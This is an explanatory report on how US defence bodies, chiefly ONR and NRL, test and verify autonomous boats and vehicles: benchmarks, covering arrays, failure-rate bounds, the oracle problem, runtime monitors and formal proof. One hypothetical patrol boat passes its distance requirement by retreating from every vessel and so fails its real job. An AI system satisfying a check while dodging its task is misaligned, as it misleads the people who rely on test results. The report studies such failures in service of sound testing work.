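# Benchmark Testing for the Verification and Validation of Autonomous Systems in US Defence Research and the Office of Naval Research

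## What verification, validation and benchmarks mean in defence autonomy

An autonomous system is a machine that receives a task and chooses its own actions, including in situations that nobody programmed it to handle. The US armed forces are buying and building autonomous boats, aircraft, ground vehicles and weapons, and someone has to judge whether each one behaves well enough to use. Verification checks that engineers built a system to its specification. Validation checks that the system does what its users need in real conditions. A benchmark is a shared test with fixed conditions and a scoring rule, so that people can compare results from different teams or machines.

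The Office of Naval Research (ONR), which funds science for the Navy and Marine Corps, has paid for research on how to verify, validate and test autonomous systems, but it has no single official benchmark suite for them. The test problems in use come from defence agencies, universities, Navy engineering centres and competitions, each with its own source of funding.

### Automation and autonomy

The Department of Defense's *Technology Investment Strategy 2015-2018* (2015), written by a joint working group, takes its definitions of "automated" and "autonomous" from an earlier Air Force Research Laboratory strategy and acknowledges that both terms were still debated. It defines an automated system as one that runs with little or no operator involvement but can perform only the specific actions its designers gave it, typically a fixed response to a well-defined task. An autonomous system has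 "intelligence-based capabilities" that let it respond to situations nobody programmed or anticipated before deployment.

An uncrewed patrol boat guarding the approach to a naval harbour might use both automation and autonomy. An autopilot that holds a heading and a bilge pump that starts when the water rises are examples of automation, because a tester can write down every response and check each one. Software that detects a fishing boat crossing ahead and a ferry coming up astern, and works out a new track between them, is autonomy. It has no list of responses to check because it generates each one as the situation arises.

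Other official definitions have a different emphasis. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, defined autonomy as a capability that makes an action automatic or, within set boundaries, self-governing, as summarised in *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015). *Autonomy Strategy and Roadmap* (Olson, 2019), a Navy Department briefing, used a Joint Staff definition of autonomy as the level of independence that humans grant a system for a given task. Under the Joint Staff definition, a commander can reduce a system's autonomy, and testers need only cover what remains. Testers cannot narrow their work in this way under the 2015 definition, because it makes unanticipated situations central to autonomy.

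### Verification, validation and the stages of testing

The Department of Defense associates verification with the question "Did you build the system correctly?" and validation with "Is it the right solution to the problem?"

Suppose the patrol boat's specification requires it to stay 200 metres from every other vessel unless ordered closer, and to obey the COLREGS, the international regulations for preventing collisions at sea. To verify the boat, engineers might prove mathematically that the steering code never commands a track inside 200 metres, or run the code against simulated traffic and measure the closest approach. To validate it, they would have to involve the harbour's security force, because a boat could meet the distance requirement by retreating from every approaching vessel and still fail to guard the harbour.

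In *Assuring Autonomy for Defense Systems*, Redfield, a roboticist at the Naval Research Laboratory (NRL), instead asks whether a system can do the right thing, whether it does, and what the right thing is. For a robot and a cup, these questions become whether the robot can pick one up, which one it picks up, and whether it should be picking up a cup at all. Redfield thinks the question of what is right is particularly troublesome for autonomous systems. People who design a robot to handle unforeseen situations cannot specify the correct action for every case in advance.

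Test and evaluation is the Pentagon's term for running tests and judging the results. Developmental testing takes place during design, to find faults and measure progress. For the patrol boat, engineers would run trials on an instrumented range, with hired boats as traffic, and fix the software the next morning. Operational testing puts real users in realistic conditions, to judge whether a system is fit for service. The sailors who will own the boat would run it through a week of night watches in a working harbour, with nobody from the manufacturer at the console. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *AVIA Provides Test, Evaluation for Autonomy Systems* (2016) describes a design-stage tool that exercises a vessel's decision logic, including collision avoidance, before the boat enters the water.

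Developmental and operational testing are stages that each involve both verification and validation. Operational testing leans towards validation because the Department of Defense defines validation as evaluation under operationally realistic conditions. For autonomous systems, the 2015 working group wanted most of the effort to come earlier, so that the final range tests would confirm evidence gathered since the first requirements. The Department's current guidance on developmental testing, the *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), takes a similar approach. It covers continuous testing, adversarial testing and runtime assurance, in which an onboard monitor overrides the autonomous software if the software is about to break a safety limit. Officials expect a system that has successfully completed this process to be ready for operational testing.

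### The parts of a benchmark

A benchmark suite is a fixed, shared set of tasks with stated conditions and a scoring rule. It has six parts, illustrated below with invented entries for the patrol boat.

| Part | What it settles | Patrol boat |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | What the system under test must do | Intercept and identify a small craft in the harbour approach |
| Conditions | Environment and other actors | Day and night, two sea states, up to six other vessels |
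| Metric | The quantity to measure | Closest approach to any vessel; time to intercept |
| Oracle | The rule or person that decides whether behaviour was correct | A software check on distance; ship's officers for the COLREGS |
| Baseline | The result to compare against | The same runs with a human at the helm |
| Pass mark | The score that counts as good enough | No approach under 200 metres in 1,000 runs |

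Tasks and conditions together make up a scenario, which is one complete test situation with its starting positions, environment, and other vessels and their behaviour. Testers learn little from a long list of scenarios that are all alike or all unrealistic, so they also consider coverage (the share of relevant operating conditions the tests have sampled) and fidelity (how closely a simulation or test range matches real conditions).

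Filling in the table for a real system is hard. The 2015 working group found no established metrics for several aspects of success, for comparison with a baseline, or for performance relative to a human operator. Its members also asked where testers would get an oracle good enough to catch emergent behaviour, which arises from interactions between parts rather than from the design of any one part.

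Deciding how much evidence is enough to call a system verified may be the hardest problem. The Verification of Autonomous Systems Working Group, a group of researchers that first met at NRL in April 2014, thought a few runs were not enough unless someone could prove that they covered the situations that matter. Existing regulators have certification thresholds, but the group considered the foundations of those thresholds "murky at best". Because no one fully understands why the existing processes work, they cannot be confidently extended to machines that choose their own actions.

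The group also wanted a way to ensure that developers do not write the tests their own systems will face. A published test suite causes a milder version of this problem, because a team can tune its boat to the known encounters and learn little about how it would handle others. One remedy is an independent test dataset, which is withheld from the developers and shares no examples with the data they used. Five years after the NRL meeting, Redfield still listed as open the question of how to design a test so that passing it indicates a more general capability, and an independent dataset does not fully answer it.

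### What people use benchmarks for

Researchers compare verification methods by applying them to the same challenge problem, a published example system with stated requirements on which several teams try their tools. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) has used this approach for vehicles that contain learning software. DARPA (2017) announced the Assured Autonomy programme to find ways of guaranteeing the safety of such vehicles, and DARPA (2020) gave priority within it to challenge problems on air, land and underwater vehicles. If one method can prove that a simulated submersible stays clear of the seabed and another cannot, researchers have learned something about the methods, even if the submersible never goes to sea. DARPA remains interested in such comparisons, and DARPA (2026) seeks rigorous, mission-relevant benchmarks for methods that explain how AI models behave.

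Buyers run different boats through the same test. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory's *Rapidly Fielding Autonomous Systems at Sea* (2024) describes ORCAstrate, a programme in which the Pentagon's research and engineering office buys commercial uncrewed boats, tries them, and decides which suit its needs. Such a comparison can rank the boats, but even the highest-ranked one may be unfit for service.

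Accepting a system into service requires a pass mark and an official who is accountable for the decision. *Stress Testing for Autonomous Systems*, from Carnegie Mellon University's National Robotics Engineering Center, presents a tool that feeds abnormal inputs to autonomy software until the software does something unsafe. The Center calls the result a benchmark and recommends it for acceptance and safety testing, arguing that the standard tests for autonomous vehicles mainly cover their physical characteristics.

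However, a test score alone is not enough to approve a system. Under the arrangements the Department of Defense described in 2015, test results are evidence for a certification board and then for the milestone decision authority, the official who decides whether a programme moves to its next phase. The board and the official accept the risk, and a good demonstration can sway them, or anyone else, more than it should. The NRL group relayed anecdotes about people who distrusted a robot but wandered around in front of it minutes after seeing it work safely in a confined setting. The group considered that trust completely undeserved.

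### The defence bodies and their roles

A 1946 law created ONR, which mainly funds research by others. Its portfolio ranges from basic science to demonstrations in realistic settings. Its chief, Rachel Riley, put its budget at roughly $3 billion a year, according to Defense One's *Navy scientists seek tech breakthroughs in areas that companies ignore* (2026).

NRL belongs to ONR and performs research itself. Its commander, Randy Cruz, told the same conference that about 80 per cent of the laboratory's $1.5 billion in revolving funds is for problems that others have asked it to solve. A verification paper with an NRL author was therefore not necessarily funded by ONR.

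DARPA runs research programmes for the whole Department, and the Air Force Research Laboratory runs them for the Air Force. The Test Resource Management Center pays for test technology and looks after test-range infrastructure. Young (2016), in *Autonomy Test & Evaluation Verification & Validation (ATEVV) Challenge Area*, reported that the Center commissioned the Georgia Tech Research Institute to study how autonomy would affect that infrastructure. The Navy's warfare centres, which are its engineering and test establishments, do much of the practical work. Zimmerman, writing for Old Dominion University, describes their part in the Naval Autonomous Systems Test Capability, a project to speed up building simulations for evaluating autonomous vessels.

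Two Pentagon offices oversee testing. One handles developmental testing and issued the 2025 guidebook, and the other is under the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation. ONR's 2026 documents call the Department of Defense the Department of War.

### From the 2011 memo to the 2015 strategy

On 19 April 2011 the Secretary of Defense named autonomy as one of seven priorities for science and technology spending in fiscal years 2013 to 2017. The Pentagon's research office set up a steering council for each priority and later renamed the councils communities of interest. The autonomy community chose four technical areas: human interaction with autonomous systems, teaming among many such systems, machine perception and reasoning, and testing.

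In a July 2012 report on autonomy, the Defense Science Board advised the Pentagon's acquisition chief to create developmental and operational test techniques for the particular difficulties of autonomy. It noted that the autonomous technology then in the field had bypassed formal testing because of the urgent needs of recent wars. The Board also wanted the services to separate autonomy software from the vehicle when setting up acquisition programmes. Stuart Young of the Army Research Laboratory, a co-chair of the later working group, quoted the advice on separating software in 2016 and added that it might be hard to carry out.

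The working group on testing signed its charter in 2014. ONR and NRL both had seats, alongside the Army and Air Force laboratories, the Test Resource Management Center, the Naval Sea Systems Command and others. Marc Steinberg of ONR and Connie Heitmeyer of NRL were charter members. The strategy that the group completed in May 2015 starts from four difficulties (more possible states than anyone can search, unpredictable environments, emergent behaviour, and communication between operator and machine) and sets five goals:

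- Better requirements. Tools should turn written requirements into precise statements, mathematical ones where possible, so that engineers can find conflicts early and generate tests automatically.
- Evidence from the design itself. Engineers should produce traceable evidence at every level of design, including proofs, and so leave less for testers to do.
- Cumulative evidence. Results from research, developmental testing and operational testing should go into standard formats that later testers can reuse.
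- Prediction and recovery while the system runs. A simple, predictable mechanism should hold complex software within safe behaviour, which moves the burden of analysis onto the mechanism.
- Reusable assurance arguments. An assurance case is a structured argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it, and the group wanted standard templates for autonomy.

Benchmarks bear most directly on cumulative evidence, because results add up only if people measured them in the same way.

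Funding for the plan was modest. Bornstein put the Pentagon's autonomy research budget for fiscal 2015 at $149 million. Young reported that only 6 to 9 per cent of autonomy development funding went to new methods of testing, verification and validation, which would be about $9 million to $13 million of that budget.

The researchers who met at NRL on 16 and 17 April 2014 were less formally organised than the Pentagon's working group. They wanted to know whether some branch of mathematics could help manage the large number of states an autonomous system can be in, and they left with a list of open problems. One of their examples was a robot that goes to the shop for a gallon of milk. Its explicit task is to fetch the milk, but it also has implicit tasks that a specification may never mention, such as crossing the street and not running people over. They also agreed on a first step towards a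 shared test problem, in which the Navy's surface warfare centre at Panama City would supply one or two public scenarios and NRL would build models of them.

Redfield counted 26 research challenges from 2014 and reported five years later that new ones, including deep learning, were appearing faster than researchers were solving the old ones. Some of this work has contributed to the IEEE Guide for Verification of Autonomous Systems, a standard whose working group Redfield chaired. The guide is in the final stages of publication, according to speaker biographies that ITEA, a professional association for testers, published for a 2026 forum.

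### What ONR has funded or joined

The ONR programme closest to the subject is *Science of Autonomy*, which Steinberg manages. Its basic research side invites work on methods that support verification and safe autonomy in complex, uncertain naval environments. Its applied side seeks systematic methods for verifying, validating and testing the techniques now emerging from basic research, as well as comparative studies of how those techniques perform on naval problems. These studies are the closest the programme comes to benchmarking, but ONR sets no common tasks or scoring rule for them. Applicants respond to ONR's general funding announcement, which is open until 31 December 2026.

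Individual awards and contributions are easier to identify. Redfield and Seto (2017) thank NRL and ONR for supporting their survey of verification challenges. By March 2016 the Pentagon's working group had submitted a project on mathematically rigorous verification to ONR's multidisciplinary university programme, but this does not establish that ONR funded it. The University of Maryland's *New Initiatives Push Toward Safe & Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2025) announces an ONR grant towards a workshop and a graduate education programme on testing autonomous systems. ONR has also backed specific tools, including a toolbox for checking neural networks, for which Charles River Analytics received up to $2 million.

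ONR funds vehicles as well as methods. Duffie (2026) reports in *‘We Think in Decades’* that Riley counted the uncrewed ships Sea Hunter and Seahawk among ONR's successful investments. Riley was speaking at a panel whose topics included more standardised testing.

ONR's current plans include testing, but the label has changed. The *Science & Technology Strategy* (Office of Naval Research, 2026) divides ONR's work into 11 focus areas and 63 research areas. One of the six research areas under AI and autonomy is "Modeling and Simulation, Testing, and Verification and Validation". When ONR briefed industry on its 15-year plans that September (Office of Naval Research, 2026), the list had shrunk to five. It now included "Agile, Assured AI and Autonomy", and none of the five mentioned testing by name. The new label does not necessarily mean that spending has changed.

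Riley's remarks suggest one reason why ONR might put methods ahead of a common benchmark. Riley said in April 2026 that anyone who trusts an autonomous system with American lives needs full confidence in what it does, and that this often "requires looking inside the black box", Defense One reported. Most benchmarks score a system's behaviour without examining how it works internally.

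## Why no finite set of tests covers open-ended behaviour

A benchmark that scores outward behaviour gives direct evidence only about the situations tested. Testers must infer how the system will behave in any other situation, and an autonomous boat will mostly meet situations they did not test. Software engineers faced this problem long before autonomous systems. They either spread their tests deliberately across the possible conditions, or draw conditions at random and estimate a failure rate from the results. Both approaches work well if testers know which conditions matter and can recognise a wrong action, but testers of autonomous systems often lack that knowledge.

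### The four challenges

The four difficulties at the start of the 2015 strategy came out of workshops that the Pentagon's working group ran in fiscal 2013.

A system's state space is the set of all situations it can be in, including the contents of its memory and the world around it. The space grows exponentially as testers add conditions, a problem called state-space explosion, and the Department of Defense concluded that nobody can search it exhaustively. Some adaptive systems also respond differently to the same input on different occasions, so a system that passes a test once may fail the same test later.

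Unpredictable environments further increase the number of possible situations. A fishing boat reacts to the patrol boat's turn, the patrol boat reacts to the fishing boat, and each reaction creates new possibilities. Past encounters matter too, because a patrol boat that has recorded two earlier approaches by the same craft may respond differently to the third. Under water, engineers may also lack a full description of the physics. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a DARPA-funded submersible that uses sonar, without GPS, to follow pipes and cables through currents that its designers could only partly model.

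Emergent behaviour can appear between boats as well as inside one. Suppose two patrol boats run the same software, and each gives way whenever another vessel comes close. Either boat behaves well alone, but the pair might sit in the harbour mouth yielding to each other while an intruder slips past. No amount of testing on a single boat would reveal this. The working group warned that such effects can start with factors that look insignificant, which a test planner has little reason to include.

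Certifiers used to try every operational situation in simulation or on a range, so operators did not have to decide how far to trust a machine. When nobody can try every situation, the operator's judgement also needs testing, which is why human-machine communication is on the list. Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, give the example of an operator who fails to notice a threat that a radar system is supposed to point out. The radar may have missed the threat. The software may have misclassified it, decided that it did not merit an alert, or presented the alert poorly. The operator may also have overlooked a good alert. A test that records only that the operator missed the threat cannot distinguish between these explanations. The paper comes from the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit that runs research centres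 for the US government, and the Pentagon's developmental testing office commissioned it.

### Counting the conditions

Suppose testers describe the patrol boat's world with 12 factors: time of day, visibility, sea state, current, rain, the number of other vessels, the type, speed, bearing and behaviour of the nearest one, the quality of the radio link, and the condition of the boat's own sensors. If each factor has four levels, the number of distinct conditions is

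4¹² = 16,777,216.

At half an hour per trial, one boat running day and night would need about 957 years to try each condition once.

Real systems have more factors than this. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists weather, terrain, background clutter, threats and teammates, each of which breaks down into many more. It estimates that the combinations could easily number in the billions to trillions. The guidebook does not derive the estimate, but 15 factors at four levels each give about 1.1 billion combinations, and 20 give about 1.1 trillion.

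These numbers rule out exhaustive testing at sea, but not necessarily on a computer. According to the same guidebook, simulations running faster than real time can test autonomy software in trillions of scenarios. If the list of conditions were complete, a large enough computer might be able to test them all.

However, the list is never complete. Current varies continuously, but the list includes only four levels of it, and using eight levels for every factor instead of four raises the count for 12 factors from 16.8 million to 68.7 billion. The list also describes only how each encounter starts. If the nearest vessel can make one of four moves at each of ten moments, each starting condition can unfold in 1,048,576 ways, and the original 16.8 million conditions become 17.6 trillion encounters. Simulations that run this fast also have to simplify the world. According to the guidebook, the methods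 that cover the most circumstances are less accurate, while the most accurate tests are slow, expensive and few.

### Covering arrays

Testers who cannot try every combination can at least make sure that every pair of settings appears in at least one test. A list of tests that does this is called a covering array. Here is a small one for three factors with two levels each.

| Test | Light | Sea | Other vessel |
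|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Calm | Fishing boat |
| 2 | Day | Rough | Ferry |
| 3 | Night | Calm | Ferry |
| 4 | Night | Rough | Fishing boat |

Three factors with two levels each give eight combinations, and the array uses four of them. Any two columns include all four pairs of settings, such as day with calm, day with rough, night with calm and night with rough. Test 4 will therefore expose a fault in the boat's software that occurs whenever it is dark and rough, but all four tests will miss a fault that occurs only when a ferry approaches on a rough night.

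Colbourn, a mathematician who has surveyed these arrays, uses "strength" for the number of factors in each combination an array covers. An array of strength two covers every pair of settings, and one of strength three covers every triple. Two factors with four levels each have 16 pairs of settings, and each test can include only one of those pairs, so an array of strength two needs at least 16 tests. Three such factors have 64 triples, so an array of strength three needs at least 64.

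Real arrays are usually larger than these minimums. *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* (2019) lists 19 tests as the smallest possible pairwise array for six four-level factors, and 21 tests for seven. Deleting five columns from an array for 12 factors leaves a valid array for seven, so the patrol boat's 12 factors need at least 21 tests.

In *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, Kuhn, Lei and Kacker (2008) needed 151 tests to cover every three-way combination of values for ten four-level factors. Randomly chosen tests took about 914 to cover the same combinations. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory, where two of the three researchers worked, publishes tables of arrays generated by its software. These arrays are not always the smallest possible, and NIST notes that the smallest size is generally unknown.

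The number of tests grows only with the logarithm of the number of factors, so scaling up the ten-factor result gives roughly 163 tests for the patrol boat. This is an estimate, since nobody has built the array here. On this estimate, testing about one condition in 100,000 is enough to include every triple.

The argument for testing only pairs or triples of values is based on how ordinary software fails. NIST found that combinations of at most four to six values could trigger every failure it studied in medical devices, a web browser, a server and a NASA database. In the NASA database, a single value triggered 67 per cent of the failures. Pairs brought the total to 93 per cent and triples to 98 per cent.

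Kuhn and colleagues also tested part of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, which is closer to the patrol boat's job. The module had 12 inputs with between two and ten values each, which makes 460,800 possible combinations. Siemens researchers had prepared 41 versions of it with realistic planted faults. Pairwise tests caught only 53 per cent of the faults, while tests covering combinations of up to five inputs caught them all. Covering combinations of up to six inputs took 17,000 tests, under 4 per cent of the 460,800, and a computer generated and ran them in minutes. In a longer guide with the same title, Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010) warn that pairwise testing may miss 10 to 40 per cent of faults or more, and call it insufficient for mission-critical software.

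It is unclear how far these results apply to autonomy. The collision-avoidance module had 12 inputs that engineers could name. A neural network that finds boats in camera images has thousands of inputs, one or more for each pixel. "Poor visibility" is a tester's label that covers many different images, and the network might fail on some of them for reasons that none of the 12 factors describes. Sparrow and colleagues doubted that traditional statistical test design could guarantee adequate coverage for such systems, because the systems' responses are too complex and nonlinear.

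Even for well-behaved software, an array covers only the factors and levels that testers listed. If nobody thought of sun glare, the array will test for it only by accident. A basic array also ignores the order of events, although the 2010 guide has a chapter on arrays that cover different sequences. A basic array usually includes each condition only once, so it provides little evidence about a system that may respond differently the next time. Testers could repeat each condition, but every repeat uses a trial that could have tested a new one.

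Covering arrays are harder to use at sea because testers cannot choose the weather, but they can still record the conditions they get. NIST has a method for calculating what share of all pairs or triples of conditions any existing set of tests covers. After a month of trials, the patrol boat's testers could find that they had never combined a strong current with a failed sensor, and go back to test that pair.

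### What a run of clean tests proves

Covering arrays help testers find faults but do not give a failure rate. To estimate one, testers need to draw trials at random from the conditions the system will operate in.

Suppose the patrol boat fails in a proportion *p* of encounters, and each trial is independent of the others. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance of happening:

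(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For small *p*, the solution is close to *p* = 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 1,000 clean trials, testers can therefore rule out failure rates above about 3 in 1,000. The patrol boat in the previous section passes if it makes no approach under 200 metres in 1,000 runs, so a pass supports only this same bound. A boat that breaks the limit on average once in every 1,000 encounters would have a 37 per cent chance of passing.

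| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time at half an hour each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 6 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 62 days |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 3 million | 171 years |

These numbers assume no failures during testing. If the boat fails once, testers need about 4,700 trials in total to support the same claim of 1 in 1,000. A good boat can also fail the test by bad luck. A boat that fails in only 1 in 10,000 encounters, ten times better than required, still has about a one in four chance of failing at least once in 2,995 trials.

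Safety requirements are often much stricter than 1 in 1,000. In *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024) give the example of a car that must have less than one accident per million hours on major highways in daylight. By the same arithmetic, showing this with 95 per cent confidence would take about 3 million hours without an accident, or 342 years for one car and more than three years for a fleet of 100. The fleet would have to collect this evidence on the road, before it had been verified as safe. Leahy and colleagues wrote for a working group of the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society whose members included Redfield of NRL.

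The armed forces already field systems they cannot test to this standard. Sparrow and colleagues give the example of systems containing energetic materials, such as explosives, for which the acceptable chance of a catastrophic failure is typically below 1 in a million or 1 in 10 million. Engineers establish those limits by analysing how the system could fail. For a conventional system, they can work out how reliable each part must be and then test each one. Leahy and colleagues think this approach will have to change for autonomy, because the parts now include software that interprets sensor data and makes plans.

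The 3/*n* bound also holds only if the trials represent the conditions the system meets in service. Suppose the patrol boat fails in one out of every ten encounters in fog and never in clear weather, and 5 per cent of its encounters in service happen in fog. Its true failure rate is 1 in 200. Testers who work only in clear weather could record 2,995 trials without a failure, report a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 and be wrong by a factor of five. Testing in unusually hard conditions makes the failure rate look too high. A clean result on a covering array does not support a 3/*n* bound either, because the array includes rare combinations far more often than they occur at sea.

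Reusing tests also invalidates the bound, because engineers can tune the software to known encounters. If the boat fails 12 of its 2,995 scenarios and they adjust the software until it passes them all, passing shows only that they fixed those 12 cases. Small variations on a few encounters have a similar problem, because testers learn much less from a thousand near-copies of one crossing situation than from a thousand different situations.

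Boats that share software are not independent of each other either. Sparrow and colleagues warn that machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in the same way, possibly at the same time. A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 could mean an occasional mishap somewhere in the fleet or every boat failing on the same foggy night, and a commander would plan very differently for the two cases.

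Test results also describe only the version of the boat that the testers examined, so they can become outdated if the boat keeps learning after delivery. The 2025 guidebook gives the example of a ground vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and teaches itself to avoid brown surfaces. The change might be barely noticeable in one place but severely limit the vehicle on brown terrain elsewhere.

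Simulated trials also raise the question of whether the simulation is realistic. Farrell and colleagues describe how developers checked a robotic arm for removing orbital debris against 20 requirements, first in simulation and then on a physical test rig. Some requirements that had seemed satisfactory in simulation ran into the limits of the real hardware. If the simulation left those limits out, running more simulated trials would not have revealed them.

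Testers could correct for many of these problems if they knew how often each condition occurs in service. Sparrow and colleagues argue that testers of autonomous systems usually will not know this, even without an enemy. This seems right for war, but less convincing for a harbour with years of traffic records, where testers could draw encounters from the records and get a useful estimate for ordinary traffic. That estimate would still not hold against an intelligent enemy, who would look for whatever makes the boat fail and do it repeatedly. *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems* (Haugh, Sparrow and Tate, 2018) gives the example of an attacker who creates illusions of nearby objects to keep triggering a drone's collision avoidance. A random sample of normal flights would almost never include such an attack.

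The guidebook recommends Bayesian statistics, which combine new results with what testers already know and can reduce the number of trials. The reduction depends on testers having relevant experience. The 2015 working group noted that safety arguments often rely on the past failures of similar systems, and that a groundbreaking autonomous system may have no predecessors.

### The oracle problem

Testers cannot count failures until someone decides what a failure is. Kuhn and colleagues call this the most glaring problem in testing, since 1,000 test inputs are little help if testers do not know what the software should do with each one.

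Testers of ordinary software have several ways around this problem. They can simply look for crashes. Programmers can add checks to the code that flag errors such as a negative speed. The most thorough method is to write a mathematical model of the correct behaviour and have a computer use it to work out the right answer for each test. Kuhn and colleagues did this for the collision-avoidance module, which is why they could run 17,000 tests in minutes. Writing the model took time and specialist knowledge, and it was possible only because someone could specify exactly what the module should do.

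This is easy for some of the patrol boat's duties. Software can measure whether the boat came within 200 metres of another vessel. But suppose a small craft with no lights is drifting towards a moored warship, and the patrol boat can block it only by going closer than 200 metres without an order. The craft's crew might have engine trouble, or they might be attackers. Experienced officers could disagree about what the patrol boat should do, and the specification may not mention the case, so a tester who has recorded the boat's every movement may still not know whether it passed.

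Leahy and colleagues attribute the difficulty to machines making decisions that people used to make. People expect a human operator to act reasonably and rarely have to write down what that means. When a machine decides, engineers have to turn "reasonable" into requirements, including legal and ethical ones that they used to address during design but not verification. Even the simple rule that a car should stop at least ten feet from a pedestrian involves recognising the pedestrian, deciding to stop and operating the brakes, and each step needs its own definition of correct behaviour. Leahy and colleagues add that it is hard to define a correct decision for a machine that has only a minimal picture of its surroundings.

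In 2018, Tesla cars on autopilot drove into stationary fire engines, showing how a system can follow its design and still do the wrong thing. Sparrow and colleagues explained that the car's radar produced many false alarms from stationary objects, so its designers had set the system to ignore those objects and left the driver to watch for real obstacles. The car could have passed a test against its specification. Whether that specification was acceptable is a question for validation, and the answer depends on how many needless stops people will tolerate to avoid a collision.

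In the other accident, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a pedestrian. Before the official investigation was complete, Sparrow and colleagues set out several possible causes. The car might have misclassified the pedestrian as something harmless, misjudged her position, predicted that she would be out of the way in time, or detected the danger and left the response to its safety driver. The failure was obvious whatever the cause, but each cause would need a different fix. Engineers who saw only the outcome could not tell whether a fix had removed the cause or only changed what happened in that one scenario.

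Haugh and colleagues, also at IDA, compared this to working out which players are responsible for a football team's wins and losses. They concluded that good overall performance in a limited set of scenarios would not generally be enough to validate a system's decisions. Both IDA papers recommended instruments that record what a machine perceived, what it inferred and why it chose its action. These records would help testers spot a boat that passed for the wrong reason, such as one that avoided a ferry only because it mistook the ferry for a rock. But testers would also need to know what the boat should have perceived and inferred, which Sparrow and colleagues found depends on the mission. For example, an internal map that omits the colour of other vessels might be adequate for avoiding collisions but useless for identifying a suspect.

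The IDA papers describe the field as it stood in 2018, but researchers have not since solved the basic problem. In a June 2026 report that grew out of a workshop held two years earlier, Farrell and colleagues still describe the assurance of autonomous systems as unresolved. They add that some of the individual difficulties already have academic solutions, but engineers in industry rarely use them.

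### Bounding the behaviour or narrowing the task

However, testers do not need to know everything a system might do if they can be sure it will never do certain things. This is the idea behind runtime assurance, which the 2015 working group wanted so that the armed forces could use learning and adaptive software without exhaustive testing. The 2025 guidebook accepts weaker evidence about the autonomous software when a validated onboard monitor is in place.

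Another option is to give the system less to do. Sparrow and colleagues note that anti-lock brakes make decisions but pose no new problem for testers, because they compare a simple sensor reading with a threshold. Restricting when and how a system is used can also make testing easier. If the Navy allowed the patrol boat to operate only in daylight, good visibility, light seas, weak current and no rain, and only with every sensor working, six of the 12 factors would be fixed. The remaining six would give 4⁶ = 4,096 conditions, which a boat could try at sea in 85 days. Certification by task also limits what must be tested, by approving a system for one job at a time.

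These measures reduce the amount of testing, but they depend on several assumptions. The first is that someone can state the limit precisely. A monitor that can enforce a distance of 200 metres cannot enforce good judgement about a drifting boat. The second is that the monitor can detect when the limit is near. If the patrol boat's radar fails to detect a kayak, a monitor that relies on the same radar will miss it too.

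The system also needs a safe fallback. Leahy and colleagues give the example of a monitor that detects that a car's brakes are weakening. The monitor cannot determine whether the car should brake earlier, avoid dangerous roads or stop altogether, so engineers have to choose and verify that response separately. For a boat, stopping in the middle of a shipping channel may be worse than carrying on. Farrell and colleagues describe one project devoted largely to a single fallback, getting an inspection drone to retrace its path out of a mine after losing its signal. The engineers had to consider collisions with the mine's walls and equipment, as well as the possibility of a fire or explosion.

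Narrowing the task works only if the task stays narrow, which is hard to guarantee in war. According to the guidebook, the GBU-12 laser-guided bomb was built for stationary targets such as buildings, but crews later found ways to use it against moving vehicles. Crews could work out how to adapt the bomb, whereas an autonomous boat that the Navy tested in daylight and then sent out at night would have to adapt by itself. The 4,096 daylight trials would provide little evidence of how well it would manage.

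Finally, a system can stay within a limit without doing its job, as when the patrol boat meets its distance requirement by retreating. Testers would still have to find out whether the boat can guard a harbour, which involves difficulties of sampling and judgement.

When engineers can state a limit precisely, they can sometimes prove mathematically that a system stays within it instead of testing a sample of cases. Haugh and colleagues gave the example of proving that a weapon cannot fire while its turret is rotating. Such a proof covers every condition in the model, including those no tester thought to try. The same researchers noted that the methods then available could handle only systems of limited size and could not prove some desirable properties, and that any change to the software could invalidate the proof.

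## Formal proof on shared challenge problems

A formal proof about control software shows that no state of a model of the software violates a written property. If the model is accurate, the proof rules out any violation of that property, whereas software that passes 2,995 random trials without a failure could still have a failure rate of 1 in 1,000.

Neural networks make formal proofs harder to find. A trained network has thousands or millions of numerical weights, and no line of code specifies when a boat should turn. A verifier, a program that searches for proofs, has to analyse the arithmetic of the whole network. The shared challenge problems for verifiers are published networks with written properties to check.

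### A network with two neurons

Take a network with two inputs, *a* and *b*, each between 0 and 1, and the output

*y* = max(0, 2*a* − *b*) + max(0, *b* − *a*).

Each term is one neuron, which outputs its weighted sum if that sum is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose *y* is a speed command that must never exceed 2.5. A verifier has to prove that this limit holds for every possible input.

The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which works out the lowest and highest value of each part separately. The sum 2*a* − *b* lies between −1 and 2, so the first neuron outputs at most 2. The sum *b* − *a* lies between −1 and 1, so the second outputs at most 1. Together they give *y* ≤ 3, which is true but too weak to prove the requirement. The first neuron reaches 2 only when *a* is 1 and *b* is 0, and the second reaches 1 only when *a* is 0 and *b* is 1. Interval arithmetic does not take into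 account that these cannot both happen at once.

A verifier can fix this by splitting the inputs into two cases.

| Case | First neuron | Second neuron | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* ≥ *b* | 2*a* − *b*, at most 2 | 0 | *y* ≤ 2 |
| *a* < *b* | Less than 1, because 2*a* − *b* is less than *a* | At most 1 | *y* < 2 |

Every input falls into one of the cases, so *y* never exceeds 2 and the requirement holds. If the limit had been 1.8, the verifier would have found the counterexample *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, which gives *y* = 2. Running the network on that input would confirm the result.

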